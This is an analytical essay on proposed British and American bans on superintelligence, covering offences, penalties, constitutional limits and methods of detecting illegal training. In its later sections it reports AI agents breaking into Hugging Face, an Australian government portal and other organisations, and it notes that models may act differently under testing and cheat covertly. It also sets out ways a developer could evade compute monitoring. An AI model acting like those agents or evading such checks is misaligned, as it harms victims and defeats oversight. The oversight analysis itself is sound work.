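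The new rules did not settle the definition of gain-of-function research. In 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, argued in Congress over whether American money had paid for such research in Wuhan, partly because they were using different definitions. Donald Trump's order of May 2025 stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain countries and paused it at home until officials wrote a new policy. The order covers experiments that seek or achieve listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if they could have significant consequences for society, so reviewers still have to predict an experiment's results before it is done.

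Funding bans also don't restrict privately funded work. Since 1996, US law has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, but government lawyers decided that the money could pay for research on embryonic stem cells if someone else had paid to destroy the embryos. Kheriaty, who opposes such research, calls this a "creative" reinterpretation in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*. The episode shows how a restriction on one step can leave the next step unrestricted. A ban on government funding would do very little to limit AGI research, because private companies pay for most of it.

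### Nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar compare their bill's maximum prison sentence of 20 years with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The US Atomic Energy Act is stricter, with a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in the unauthorised development of an atomic weapon. But the shortage of fissile material has probably done more than the threat of prison to prevent people from building bombs privately.

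A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb requires, and concentrating it takes a specialised plant. International inspectors track the material by weight, and treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a weapon.

Controlling knowledge has been much harder. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. In 1979, the US government won a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when similar information appeared elsewhere. A ban on publishing AI research would face the same difficulty.

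No private group is known to have built nuclear weapons, but nine countries have them. US law reserves nuclear weapons work for the government instead of banning it altogether.

Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* described the senator as wanting superintelligence to be as "radioactive" as enriched uranium. AI chips are the closest equivalent to the uranium, since only a few companies can make the best ones. But businesses buy these chips in huge numbers for ordinary work, while highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. Unlike stolen uranium, a model's stolen weights can be copied, so a thief can run as many copies of the model as the available computers allow.

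### The analogy with AGI

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter cited human cloning, heritable changes to human genes and gain-of-function research as evidence that society can pause dangerous technologies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, had already listed many technologies that people had held back for ethical or safety reasons, and concluded that such restraint was common.

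In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue the opposite. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. They think the usual examples involve technologies with modest benefits or good substitutes. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else gives a country the same power, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

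The record gives some support to both views. Bans on cloning and on growing embryos past 14 days held where few people stood to gain from breaking them, but many would gain from breaking a ban on AGI research. Still, most countries have never built nuclear weapons, even though many could have, so restraint is possible even when a technology offers a large military advantage. Treaties, alliances and control of materials all helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

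Campaigners also have the advantage that few organisations can train the most powerful models, probably fewer than there are fertility clinics in Britain. Those organisations' data centres are much easier to find than a laboratory growing embryos. This advantage would weaken if training became cheaper, or if a powerful model's weights were stolen or published.

A ban on superintelligence would have to meet a higher standard than earlier bans, though. He Jiankui's breach led to the births of three children, and the Sverdlovsk leak killed dozens of people. Society survived both and could tighten its rules afterwards. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, one successful violation could end human control.

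They would reply that the same danger gives everyone a reason to obey a ban. A scientist who clones a baby does not expect to die from it, and a government that builds a nuclear bomb expects to control it. If Sobel is right, no government could expect to control a superintelligence. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a warning against relying on this argument alone. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use, but Soviet leaders thought the weapons were useful and kept building them. A government that believed it could control a superintelligence might likewise build one.

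## Offences, penalties and constitutional limits

One successful breach of a superintelligence ban could be impossible to undo, so the British and American bills would punish people for risky work before anyone has built a superintelligence. Courts already convict people for creating risks, for example by driving dangerously. But the law has to make clear which risks are criminal, and defendants need a fair chance to answer the charge.

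### What a British prosecutor would have to prove

Clause 7 of ControlAI's May draft makes it a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. It also makes it a crime to engage in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. The clause numbers here are from the May draft and may differ in any version Parliament prints.

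The intentional offence is broader than it looks because "facilitate" covers any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. If a security company trained a model to break into customers' networks by itself, a prosecutor would apparently only have to prove that the company meant to improve the model's hacking, even if it had no interest in superintelligence.

The company could not defend itself against that charge by showing that it hoped to produce benefits, followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as secondary to other research. These exclusions do not apply to the reckless offence, for which the court must consider the defendant's precautions, but the court would disregard extra precautions meant to manage a superintelligence's risks instead of preventing its development. For example, it would consider a laboratory's efforts to keep a model bad at hacking, but not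 a secure facility built to contain a model that was good at it.

Under clause 8, a person acts with reckless disregard if there was a substantial risk that their work could develop or facilitate a superintelligence, and they either failed to give that risk due consideration or went ahead anyway. The test also requires that a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have acted differently. This is stricter than ordinary English criminal law. Since a 2003 House of Lords ruling in an arson case, courts have usually required a reckless defendant to have been aware of the risk. Under the draft, a manager who never considered the risk could face life in prison. The best argument for the stricter test is that the usual rule would reward laboratories that avoided testing their models.

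Two rules would make the offence easier to prove. First, the court would presume a substantial risk if the work had resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or was materially connected with one. Second, failure to take the precautions prescribed by ministers would be enough to establish recklessness, if the failure was connected with the risk and there was no evidence to the contrary. A prosecutor could therefore use a breach of technical regulations to prove a crime that carries a life sentence.

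The draft lets a defendant produce evidence against the second shortcut, but does not clearly allow evidence against the presumption of risk. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the presumption of innocence, requires states to keep such presumptions within reasonable limits. A British court would probably let the defendant challenge the presumption of risk. The drafters could avoid the argument by adding the words "unless the contrary is shown".

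### Employees and managers

Clause 22 would make individuals liable for a company's offence if they were wholly or partly responsible for it, or if they took part in activities that contributed to it. The prosecution would not have to show that an employee knew the work was illegal. To escape conviction, the employee would have to show all of the following:

- that they had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might contribute to an offence;
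- that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so;
- that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

A technician who replaced a faulty cable in a data centre could probably meet these conditions. An engineer who noticed that a model was becoming dangerous, warned her managers and kept working after they overruled her would fail the second condition, because she knew about the danger. A colleague who never looked at the test results might also fail it, but he could dispute what he should have known.

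In 2001, the House of Lords considered a drugs law that seemed to require a man facing life imprisonment to prove that he had not known there was cocaine in his bag. Most of the judges thought he should only have to raise some evidence of this, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. Courts might read clause 22 the same way, which would make prosecutions harder but would mean that junior staff no longer had to prove their innocence.

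### Prison, fines and destroyed models

The penalties in the British draft vary widely, and so does the mental element.

| Offence in the British draft | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or facilitating a superintelligence (clause 7) | Intention or reckless disregard | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating a superintelligence (clause 9) | Intention | The same |
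| Automated AI research (clause 14) | Intention | The same |
| Ignoring prescribed precautions (clause 13) | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine, with limits set by ministers |
| Giving false information to the government, or hiding or destroying required records (clause 19) | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Obstructing inspectors or disobeying enforcement orders (clause 30) | Intention for obstruction; otherwise none, with a reasonable excuse as a defence | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

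For a company with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine for the most serious offences would be £2 billion. If the offence continued, the court could add up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about £2.7 million a day. These figures are higher than the EU's maximum fines for prohibited AI practices.

The fine would be much less threatening to a new company. The draft bases it on turnover in the year before the offence, so a start-up that had raised billions of pounds from investors but had no sales could be fined no more than £18 million, apart from any daily fine, which would also depend on turnover. A limit based on assets or spending on computing power would fix this.

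Such a company would have more to fear from forfeiture. After a conviction for developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence, the court must confiscate any relevant model weights, training data, code, hardware and research records, including copies, and then order them destroyed unless investigators need them. The draft defines these items as things used in or produced by work on a superintelligence, so a company convicted over a less capable model could argue that the model did not qualify. The draft also has no exception for other people's property, so a cloud company that rented chips to a laboratory could lose them without having done anything wrong. Letting innocent owners ask for their property back would make the clause easier to defend under the European Convention.

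### The American "corporate death penalty"

The US bill's 20-year maximum sentence would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people without a company affiliation who recklessly violated the law, according to Tom's Guide. Junior laboratory employees would therefore appear not to face prison. The penalties also cover attempts to violate or circumvent the ban and the pause, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate.

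Sanders and Casar also promise a "corporate death penalty". Before the bill's text came out, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained the term as a legal action that permanently dissolves a company and cancels its charter. Tom's Guide describes narrower penalties in the introduced bill, under which companies could lose their authorisation to operate and the government could seize intellectual property and assets associated with a violation.

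Cancelling a company's charter and dissolving the company are different punishments. American companies usually get their legal existence from a state, most often Delaware, but the charter in the Sanders bill is a federal permission to work on advanced AI. If the new department cancelled it, the company would still exist and could sell something else. To dissolve the company, a court would have to appoint someone to close the business, sell its property and pay its creditors. There is a federal precedent in RICO, the organised-crime statute, which lets judges dissolve an enterprise as long as they provide for the rights of innocent people. The company's model weights would have to be forfeited first, or the person closing the business might sell them to the highest bidder.

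Losing authorisation can by itself destroy a company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up its right to audit American public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and its business collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. A superintelligence law could reduce this danger by suspending a company's AI work immediately but delaying dissolution until its appeals had ended.

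### One laboratory under both bills

Suppose a London laboratory trains a model to repair software. The training also makes the model better at breaking into a test network without help, which nobody at the laboratory wanted. Its success rate rises from 10% to 60%.

The British intentional offence would not apply, because the laboratory designed the training to improve repairs, not attacks. For the reckless offence, the prosecution would call an expert to show that the improvement was meaningful, and the court would then presume a substantial risk. If the laboratory had skipped the data filtering that ministers required, and the filtering would have limited the model's hacking skill, that failure would establish recklessness unless the laboratory produced evidence to the contrary. The laboratory could also face the lesser charge of ignoring the precautions.

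If the laboratory had followed every rule, the prosecutor would need to show that a reasonable competitor would have stopped or taken more care. The laboratory's surprise would be only a weak defence, because skill at repairing software often transfers to attacking it, and the draft requires developers to check for this. Earlier warnings would be important evidence. If a test halfway through had shown three successes in ten and the managers had continued without investigating, a jury could well convict them.

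After the final test, nobody could claim to be surprised. Each further day of the same training could count as a new offence, and the managers who approved it would be the most obvious defendants. Engineers who continued the training would have to rely on the three-part defence in clause 22, which they would probably fail to establish.

If the laboratory were in California and had trained the model with fewer than 10^25 operations, the American pause would not apply. But the bill's list of banned traits includes the ability to break into computers, so prosecutors would focus on whether the company's decision-makers had been reckless. American criminal law usually defines recklessness as consciously ignoring a serious risk. That would be difficult to prove for the period before the test, but much easier if an executive had read the results and kept the model anyway, because the ban covers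 possession. Training with more than 10^25 operations would violate the pause whether or not the model could hack anything.

### What self-reporting would change

Clause 23 of the British draft would require ministers to set up a scheme so that fear of prosecution did not stop people from reporting accidents. To qualify, a laboratory would have to show that it had taken certain measures to avoid an offence. The London laboratory would probably qualify if it had filtered its data and reported the result promptly, but probably not if it had skipped the filtering. The scheme would therefore do least to encourage reporting by laboratories that had not taken those measures.

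Under the draft, the regulations would determine whether a qualifying laboratory escapes prosecution. Clause 37 would let prosecutors use information obtained through the Act's enforcement powers, which might include the laboratory's own report. The Act would come into force three months after royal assent, but ministers would have six months to make the self-reporting rules, so for up to three months a laboratory could commit an offence and have no scheme under which to report it.

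An employee could report through a separate whistle-blowing scheme, which offers immunity from prosecution "under this Part" to people who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. But that Part of the draft deals with enforcement, and the main offences are in other Parts. An engineer who warned her managers might therefore have immunity for obstructing an inspector but not for helping to build the model. Changing "Part" to "Act" would extend the immunity to the main offences.

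The American sponsors' one-page summary mentions no protection for companies that report themselves. A company that told the department about its hacking model might be admitting that it possesses a banned system. An exemption for companies that report within a few days and stop using the model would remove much of this risk.

### Vague crimes

Due process under the US Constitution requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that increased sentences for people previously convicted of crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate its risk, which they could not do consistently. Defence lawyers would make the same objection to traits that "could lead to" superintelligence,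 since nobody has seen that happen.

Prosecutors could reply that the court in *Johnson* distinguished judging the risk of an imagined typical offence from judging the risk of what a defendant actually did. Juries do the latter all the time, and in an AI case they would have a real model and real test results to consider. A recklessness requirement would also help, because courts have often held that a mental element makes an uncertain law fairer. But it cannot cure every uncertainty, since an executive can hardly ignore the risk of building a superintelligence if neither he nor the jury can tell what one is.

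The pause is much safer from a vagueness challenge, because a developer can count computing operations. A court could also strike out an unclear phrase and leave the rest of the Act in force.

In Britain, the challenge would come under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without a law that people can reasonably foresee and understand. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that a supermarket manager's conviction for selling products reserved for pharmacies did not breach Article 7, even though French courts had disagreed about what counted as a medicine. The judges said that professionals can be expected to take special care and get legal advice. The British offences might survive on this basis, since AI companies have many lawyers, but French courts had already decided many cases about medicines, and new AGI offences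 would have no such case law.

Article 7 also forbids retrospective punishment. If ministers tightened the precautions in June, a laboratory could not be convicted under the new rules for work it did in May, although it might have to stop work it had begun lawfully.

Clause 20 of the bill contains a drafting error. It sets the fine for an offence under clause 13(7), but that clause only requires ministers to review their assessment of the dangers. The offence of ignoring precautions is in clause 13(9). Judges can correct an obvious mistake in a statute, but they are cautious when the correction would punish someone. Parliament should correct the reference before passing the bill.

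### Training and publishing as speech

In the 1990s, US export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, and people needed a licence to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued over a program he had written. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that his source code was protected expression and that officials had too much discretion to block its publication. The court withdrew the decision when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

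The law professor Peter Junger won a similar ruling from another appeals court in 2000. The judges held that source code was protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. They also said the government could consider what the code did when run. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a third court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any message in its code.

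Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn from them as a programmer can from Bernstein's program. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in Lawfare in 2024 that there is no general constitutional right to distribute weights, partly because people use them to run systems rather than to communicate. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that much of what AI programs write should be protected, because of the interests of the companies that build them and the people who read their answers. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, arguing that no person intends to communicate a particular answer.

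Even if Volokh and his colleagues are right, the ban might survive. Courts often uphold a law that restricts speech incidentally if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Preventing a machine from overpowering humanity would easily count as important. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, and gave considerable weight to the government's national security concerns. A challenger would have a better chance against the charter system, because developers would need official approval before releasing a model, much as Bernstein did for his program. Clear criteria, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a judge would make the charter system easier to defend.

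Training looks more like conduct than speech, but a company could argue that it is the first step in producing protected text, as buying paper is for a newspaper. The government would answer that the law restricts the machine's power, regardless of what text it produces.

Publishing a paper about a better training method is the clearest case of speech. The British draft might cover it, since a good method could facilitate the development of superintelligence. The European Convention lets governments restrict expression when necessary for national security, but a court would want evidence that the particular paper poses a serious danger. Lawmakers could avoid most of these cases by exempting the publication of general research while still banning the training runs.

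### Freedom of science

Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research shall be "free of constraint". The Charter allows limits that are set out in law, serve a legitimate aim, are proportionate and leave the essence of the right intact. It would apply to an EU ban on superintelligence and to national laws that implement EU law, but it no longer applies in Britain.

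Article 5(3) of the German Basic Law protects science even more strongly, because it contains no express power to restrict research. German courts allow limits only to protect other constitutional interests, such as life and health. A researcher could object that a ban would stop research immediately to prevent a speculative danger from superintelligence.

The German government could cite a 2010 ruling in which the Federal Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops. The judges accepted that the legislature could act while scientists were still uncertain about the long-term consequences. Human cloning has also been a crime in Germany since 1991. The state has a constitutional duty to protect life, so it would have a good argument for banning work that might threaten everyone's lives. A ban on all large training runs would be harder to justify, especially if licensing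 experiments could provide similar protection.

### Powers left to ministers

The British draft would let ministers decide much of what is criminal. They would issue regulations setting the precautions, which affect who is guilty of the reckless offence, and the maximum fine for ignoring them. The regulations would take effect unless Parliament voted against them. The House of Commons last rejected regulations of this kind in 1979.

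The drafters meant Parliament to vote on any new precursor skill or line of research, but the clause on research cites the wrong subsection. Read literally, the clause would let a minister, without a vote, make another kind of research punishable by life imprisonment.

Ministers already have a similar power over drugs under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which lets them add a substance to the most serious class, where supply carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. But they must first consult an expert council, and both Houses must approve the order. AI changes quickly enough to justify a similar power, but the bill should include both safeguards and allow temporary orders in emergencies.

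In the United States, the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate decisions to officials if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. In 1991, the court upheld a law that allowed the attorney general to ban new drugs temporarily, with criminal penalties, because Congress had listed the factors he had to consider. A similar list would help the new Department of Artificial Intelligence defend its rules.

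### Deterrence and disclosure

Research on crime, including a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, has generally found that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. Most of this evidence concerns street crime, and executives may weigh fines against profits more carefully than burglars weigh their risks. If a company expected to gain £5 billion from an illegal model and had a one in ten chance of paying a £2 billion fine, the expected cost would be £200 million, so the fine alone would not stop it. The threat of prison might, because directors would have to serve the sentence themselves, and employees could refuse an order that might send them to jail.

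Severe penalties lose some of their effect if they are the same for offences of different seriousness. Under the British draft, automated AI research carries the same maximum penalty as building a superintelligence. A manager who had already committed the lesser offence would therefore have less reason to stop before committing the greater one. The court would have to consider the offender's role, precautions and cooperation at sentencing, but a fixed lower maximum for precursor offences would give a clearer incentive to stop.

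The penalties for concealment make this worse. A manager who hid the London laboratory's test results could face two years in prison, while reporting them might expose him to a charge that carries a life sentence. If he thought inspectors were unlikely to find the results, he would have a strong reason to hide them.

Regulators in other fields have offered leniency to those who report their own violations. American pilots who report an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. In 1993, the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first qualifying member of a price-fixing cartel to report it before an investigation had begun. Applications then rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

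Leniency for cartel members who confess is a useful model for deliberate breaches, because each conspirator has to worry that another will confess first. The pilots' reporting scheme suits accidents better, since it also collects information that can prevent the next one. A superintelligence law could use both by protecting a laboratory that promptly reports an unexpected skill and stops the training, and by giving immunity to the first employee who reveals a secret project. Life sentences would then be reserved for people who knowingly continued prohibited work.

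## How violations could be detected

Even a life sentence does little to deter a manager who expects inspectors to find nothing. The chance of detection depends largely on the size of the violation, because using more chips, electricity and employees leaves more evidence.

| Breach | Example | Physical traces | Likeliest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large training run | 10,000 H100 chips for 29 days | About 14 megawatts of power and $310 million of chips | Chip sales, electricity records, staff |
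| A modest run using better algorithms | 370 chips for 29 days, three years from now | About half a megawatt, or $520,000 in rent | Cloud customer records, staff |
| A research idea on paper | A better training method in a notebook | None | A colleague or a publication |

The second example assumes that the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year.

### Registers of suppliers and customers

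Under Clause 12 of ControlAI's May draft, the Home Secretary would designate companies that supply computing power in Britain, giving priority to those with a significant national share, and publish their names. Each designated supplier would record who its customers were, how much computing power each received and what they wanted it for. Officials could ask for this record at any time.

Suppliers would also regularly report their total capacity and every customer using more than a set share of it. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of breaking the law. Cloud companies already keep most of this information to bill their customers, so the register would cost them little.

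These records would quickly reveal a customer who rented 10,000 chips for a month, but a smaller customer might not appear in the returns. If ministers set the share at 5%, the returns would omit a customer using 4,000 of a large supplier's 100,000 chips, while including one using 400 of a small supplier's 5,000. The omitted customer could perform 10^25 operations in about ten weeks. A fixed number of chips would therefore be a better trigger than a percentage.

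Suppliers would record a customer's purpose only "so far as is known to the provider", so they would not have to ask. A laboratory that owned its chips would be harder still to monitor, because it would have no customers to list. If ministers designated it as a supplier, it would report how many chips it had but not what it was doing with them. Requiring owners to report their own large training runs would close this gap.

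The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which lapsed without passing, was stricter about identity. It would have required chip sellers and cloud companies to collect a customer's name, internet address and real owners, and the place where the customer would use the product. Knowing the real owners matters because a laboratory could set up five companies and have each rent a fifth of the chips. But the checks would have applied only to foreign customers, so they would not have caught a Californian laboratory that broke an American ban.

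### Data centres, electricity and chip locations

The European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, enough for several hundred H100s, to report their energy performance every year. Sanders's data-centre moratorium would require quarterly public reports on each AI data centre's energy use. The bill's Senate text would also let the Secretary of Energy check the reports through subpoenas, written questions and inspections.

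That bill covers sites above 20 megawatts if they have the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI equipment. A site just below 20 megawatts could hold about 14,000 H100s and perform 10^25 operations in three weeks. Smaller sites count only if they develop or run AI models "at scale". The bill does not define that term, and nobody can judge from outside the building whether a site meets it.

Electricity records can give some indication of what a data centre is doing. A large training run usually draws a fairly steady load for weeks, while a chatbot's load tends to rise and fall with how many people are using it through the day. A company could make the two harder to tell apart by training on spare chips at night. And if algorithms improved sixfold a year, the 46 chips needed after three years would draw about 64 kilowatts, roughly as much as a rapid charger for electric cars and too little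 to make an electricity company suspicious.

Location checks could show whether chips had left the site where their owner registered them. A computer in a known place sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that returns within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A cheat can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but not closer. The method fails if someone copies the key to another machine.

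In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers track the location of their chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. Software checks cost little, but they do not show what a chip is calculating.

### Checking a training run

An enforcer can start with developers' declarations of how they use their chips. The EU already requires developers to give notice when a model reaches 10^25 operations, and the Sanders bill would require a plan before development. Officials could then compare the declared work with what the hardware can do.

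A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed performs about 1.25 × 10^26 operations in a year. If its owner declared only 8 × 10^25, the difference would be enough for four secret runs of 10^25 operations each. But the owner could explain the difference by saying that the chips had run at 26% of full speed. Faults and idle time make that explanation believable, so inspectors would need records of individual runs.

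In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check those records:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps the data, code and intermediate versions of every training run.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and asks the developer which run produced each snapshot.
4. The inspector repeats a short part of that run and checks that it gives the same result.

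A secret run would leave snapshots that the developer could not explain. If a laboratory used 100 of its 10,000 chips for such a run, an inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 100. If the laboratory used only 10 chips, the chance would fall to 26%, and the inspector would need to examine nearly 2,600 chips to have a 95% chance again.

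Repeating 1% of a 10^25 run would cost about $140,000 in chip rental, which a government could easily afford. The technical obstacles are greater. Chips need new firmware (their built-in software) to take the snapshots, and rounding can make two honest runs differ slightly, so inspectors have to allow small mismatches that a cheat might exploit. Inspectors also need access to the developer's most valuable secrets, and the scheme misses unregistered chips. Researchers have tested related methods on small models, but to enforce a ban, the methods would have to work across a whole data centre whose owner may be trying to defeat them.

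Until then, inspectors would depend mostly on ordinary logs, which the developer writes and could alter. Clause 27 of the British draft would let ministers order a company to preserve its data and equipment. Such an order would come too late if the company had already deleted its logs, so rules requiring routine record-keeping would be more useful.

### Inspections and secret tests

Clause 25 would let inspectors enter business premises, copy records, demand explanations and operate any AI system they found. They would have to arrive at a reasonable time with proof of their authority, but the draft does not require them to give notice or get a judge's approval. They could visit regulated suppliers and developers without suspecting an offence. To inspect anyone else, ministers would need reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the development or automated-research bans.

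Inspectors could not use this power to enter a private home. Forty-six chips might fit in a home garage, and the police would need a warrant under ordinary criminal law to search there.

Developers could not watch or record the tests, except as needed to provide technical help. This would be hard to arrange on a company's own servers, because its monitoring software normally records users' prompts. Inspectors would have to make sure the software was off or run the model on their own machines. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than ten. A practical test system might need 16 chips, at a cost of about $500,000.

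An inspection can reveal dangerous skills that a developer has not reported or has not noticed. Models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so failing to find such skills is weaker evidence than finding them. A laboratory may also keep hundreds of versions of its models, and inspectors can test only those they know about. They would need the training records to tell whether the version they were testing was the most capable one.

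Under clause 26, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop an activity while inspectors investigated. The draft sets no time limit on such an order, although it limits an emergency direction to six months unless renewed. If the inspectors were wrong, the company could lose months of work.

The American testing bill, S. 2938, would also use classified tests. According to CongressDocket, these would include attempts to defeat a model's safeguards using skilled attackers' methods, and independent experts would take part where feasible. But according to LegisTrack, the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A permanent ban would need inspectors for as long as it remained in force.

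Testing AI models before release in the United States currently depends on developers' cooperation. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before publishing them. A company planning to break a ban would not share its models through this process.

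### Employees who report a breach

Hardware records cannot reveal a research idea that exists only on paper. Unless the inventor publishes it, authorities will learn of it only if someone who knows about it reports it. Employees can also explain why a company trained a model, which is hard to infer from its chips but important for proving intent or recklessness.

The chance that someone will report a secret project grows with the size of the project. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one report that year is about 87%. With 10, it is about 18%. People in a small team may also be less likely to report because they are close friends, or own shares that would become worthless if the government closed the company. Large companies can reduce the risk of a report by telling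 most employees only about their own part of the work.

Clause 24 of the British draft would require a secure, anonymous way to reach a law enforcement authority, give whistleblowers some immunity from prosecution, and set criminal penalties for retaliating against them. It would also apply the protections of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which already lets British workers claim compensation if an employer punishes them for reporting wrongdoing. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

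A reporting line is cheap to run, but officials need experts to tell real violations from workplace disputes and misunderstandings. There is some evidence that AI researchers will speak out even when it may harm them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Global News reported. But his warning was about the technology in general, and an employee who revealed a particular secret project would face greater legal risk.

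Britain could also pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. At 10%, a £2 billion fine would bring the informant £200 million, more than enough to replace lost shares. Rewards that large would also attract false reports, so the law would need to cap them.

### The incidents of 2026

The AI break-ins of 2026 give some idea of how quickly anyone notices when an AI system does something forbidden, though they were accidents rather than attempts to evade a ban.

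| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed | When others were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July | Hugging Face told the public on 16 July and OpenAI did so in late July; the date of any report to the authorities is unclear |
| An OpenAI agent accessed Australia's Medicare portal | June | Unclear, but no later than 10 September | OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September |
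| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | During a review after OpenAI's July disclosure | Anthropic told the public on 30 July |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents as the likely attackers, and by then the victim had already made the attack public. There was plenty of evidence. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. OpenAI's first account was also incomplete. It later acknowledged that its system had accessed four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

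The Australian government waited much longer to be told. OpenAI emailed a department's generic address between 10 and 14 weeks after the agent accessed the files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email. He said that the agent had reached non-public as well as public files, and he set up a task force to review how Australia responds to such incidents, Global News reported. OpenAI said it had found the activity in a review, but the date of that discovery is unclear, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from failing to notice the access and how much from failing to report it.

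The breaches by Anthropic's models dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mondaq reported that Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own tests. Anthropic might have found them months earlier if it had routinely searched its logs.

These cases are a strong reason not to rely on companies' own reports. Both companies disclosed embarrassing breaches, so voluntary reporting has some value, but they did so late, and no regulator found any of the three breaches first. Illegal training would also be harder to detect in one respect than the Hugging Face attack, because a laboratory training a forbidden model on its own machines leaves no outside victim with a damaged server to investigate.

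Reporting deadlines would solve only part of the problem. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that does not search its logs may never trigger the deadline. The British draft encourages laboratories to report themselves but does not expressly require developers to report incidents. A better rule would require developers to search the records of autonomous systems regularly and tell a named official within days of finding a breach.

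Searching logs for violations may become harder. Research by the UK AI Security Institute suggests that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, Mondaq reported. The institute uses "cheating" to mean that a model goes beyond its task or breaks the rules it was given. Reviewers could use other AI systems to read the logs, but somebody would still have to check the reviewers' work.

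### Staff and skill

The UK AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It is probably the best prepared of the government bodies that might enforce a ban, because its researchers already test leading models. But it tests them by agreement with the companies and has no legal power to demand access. Clause 31 of the British draft would let the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority such as the institute. Developers might then share less with its researchers, because their answers could become evidence in a criminal trial.

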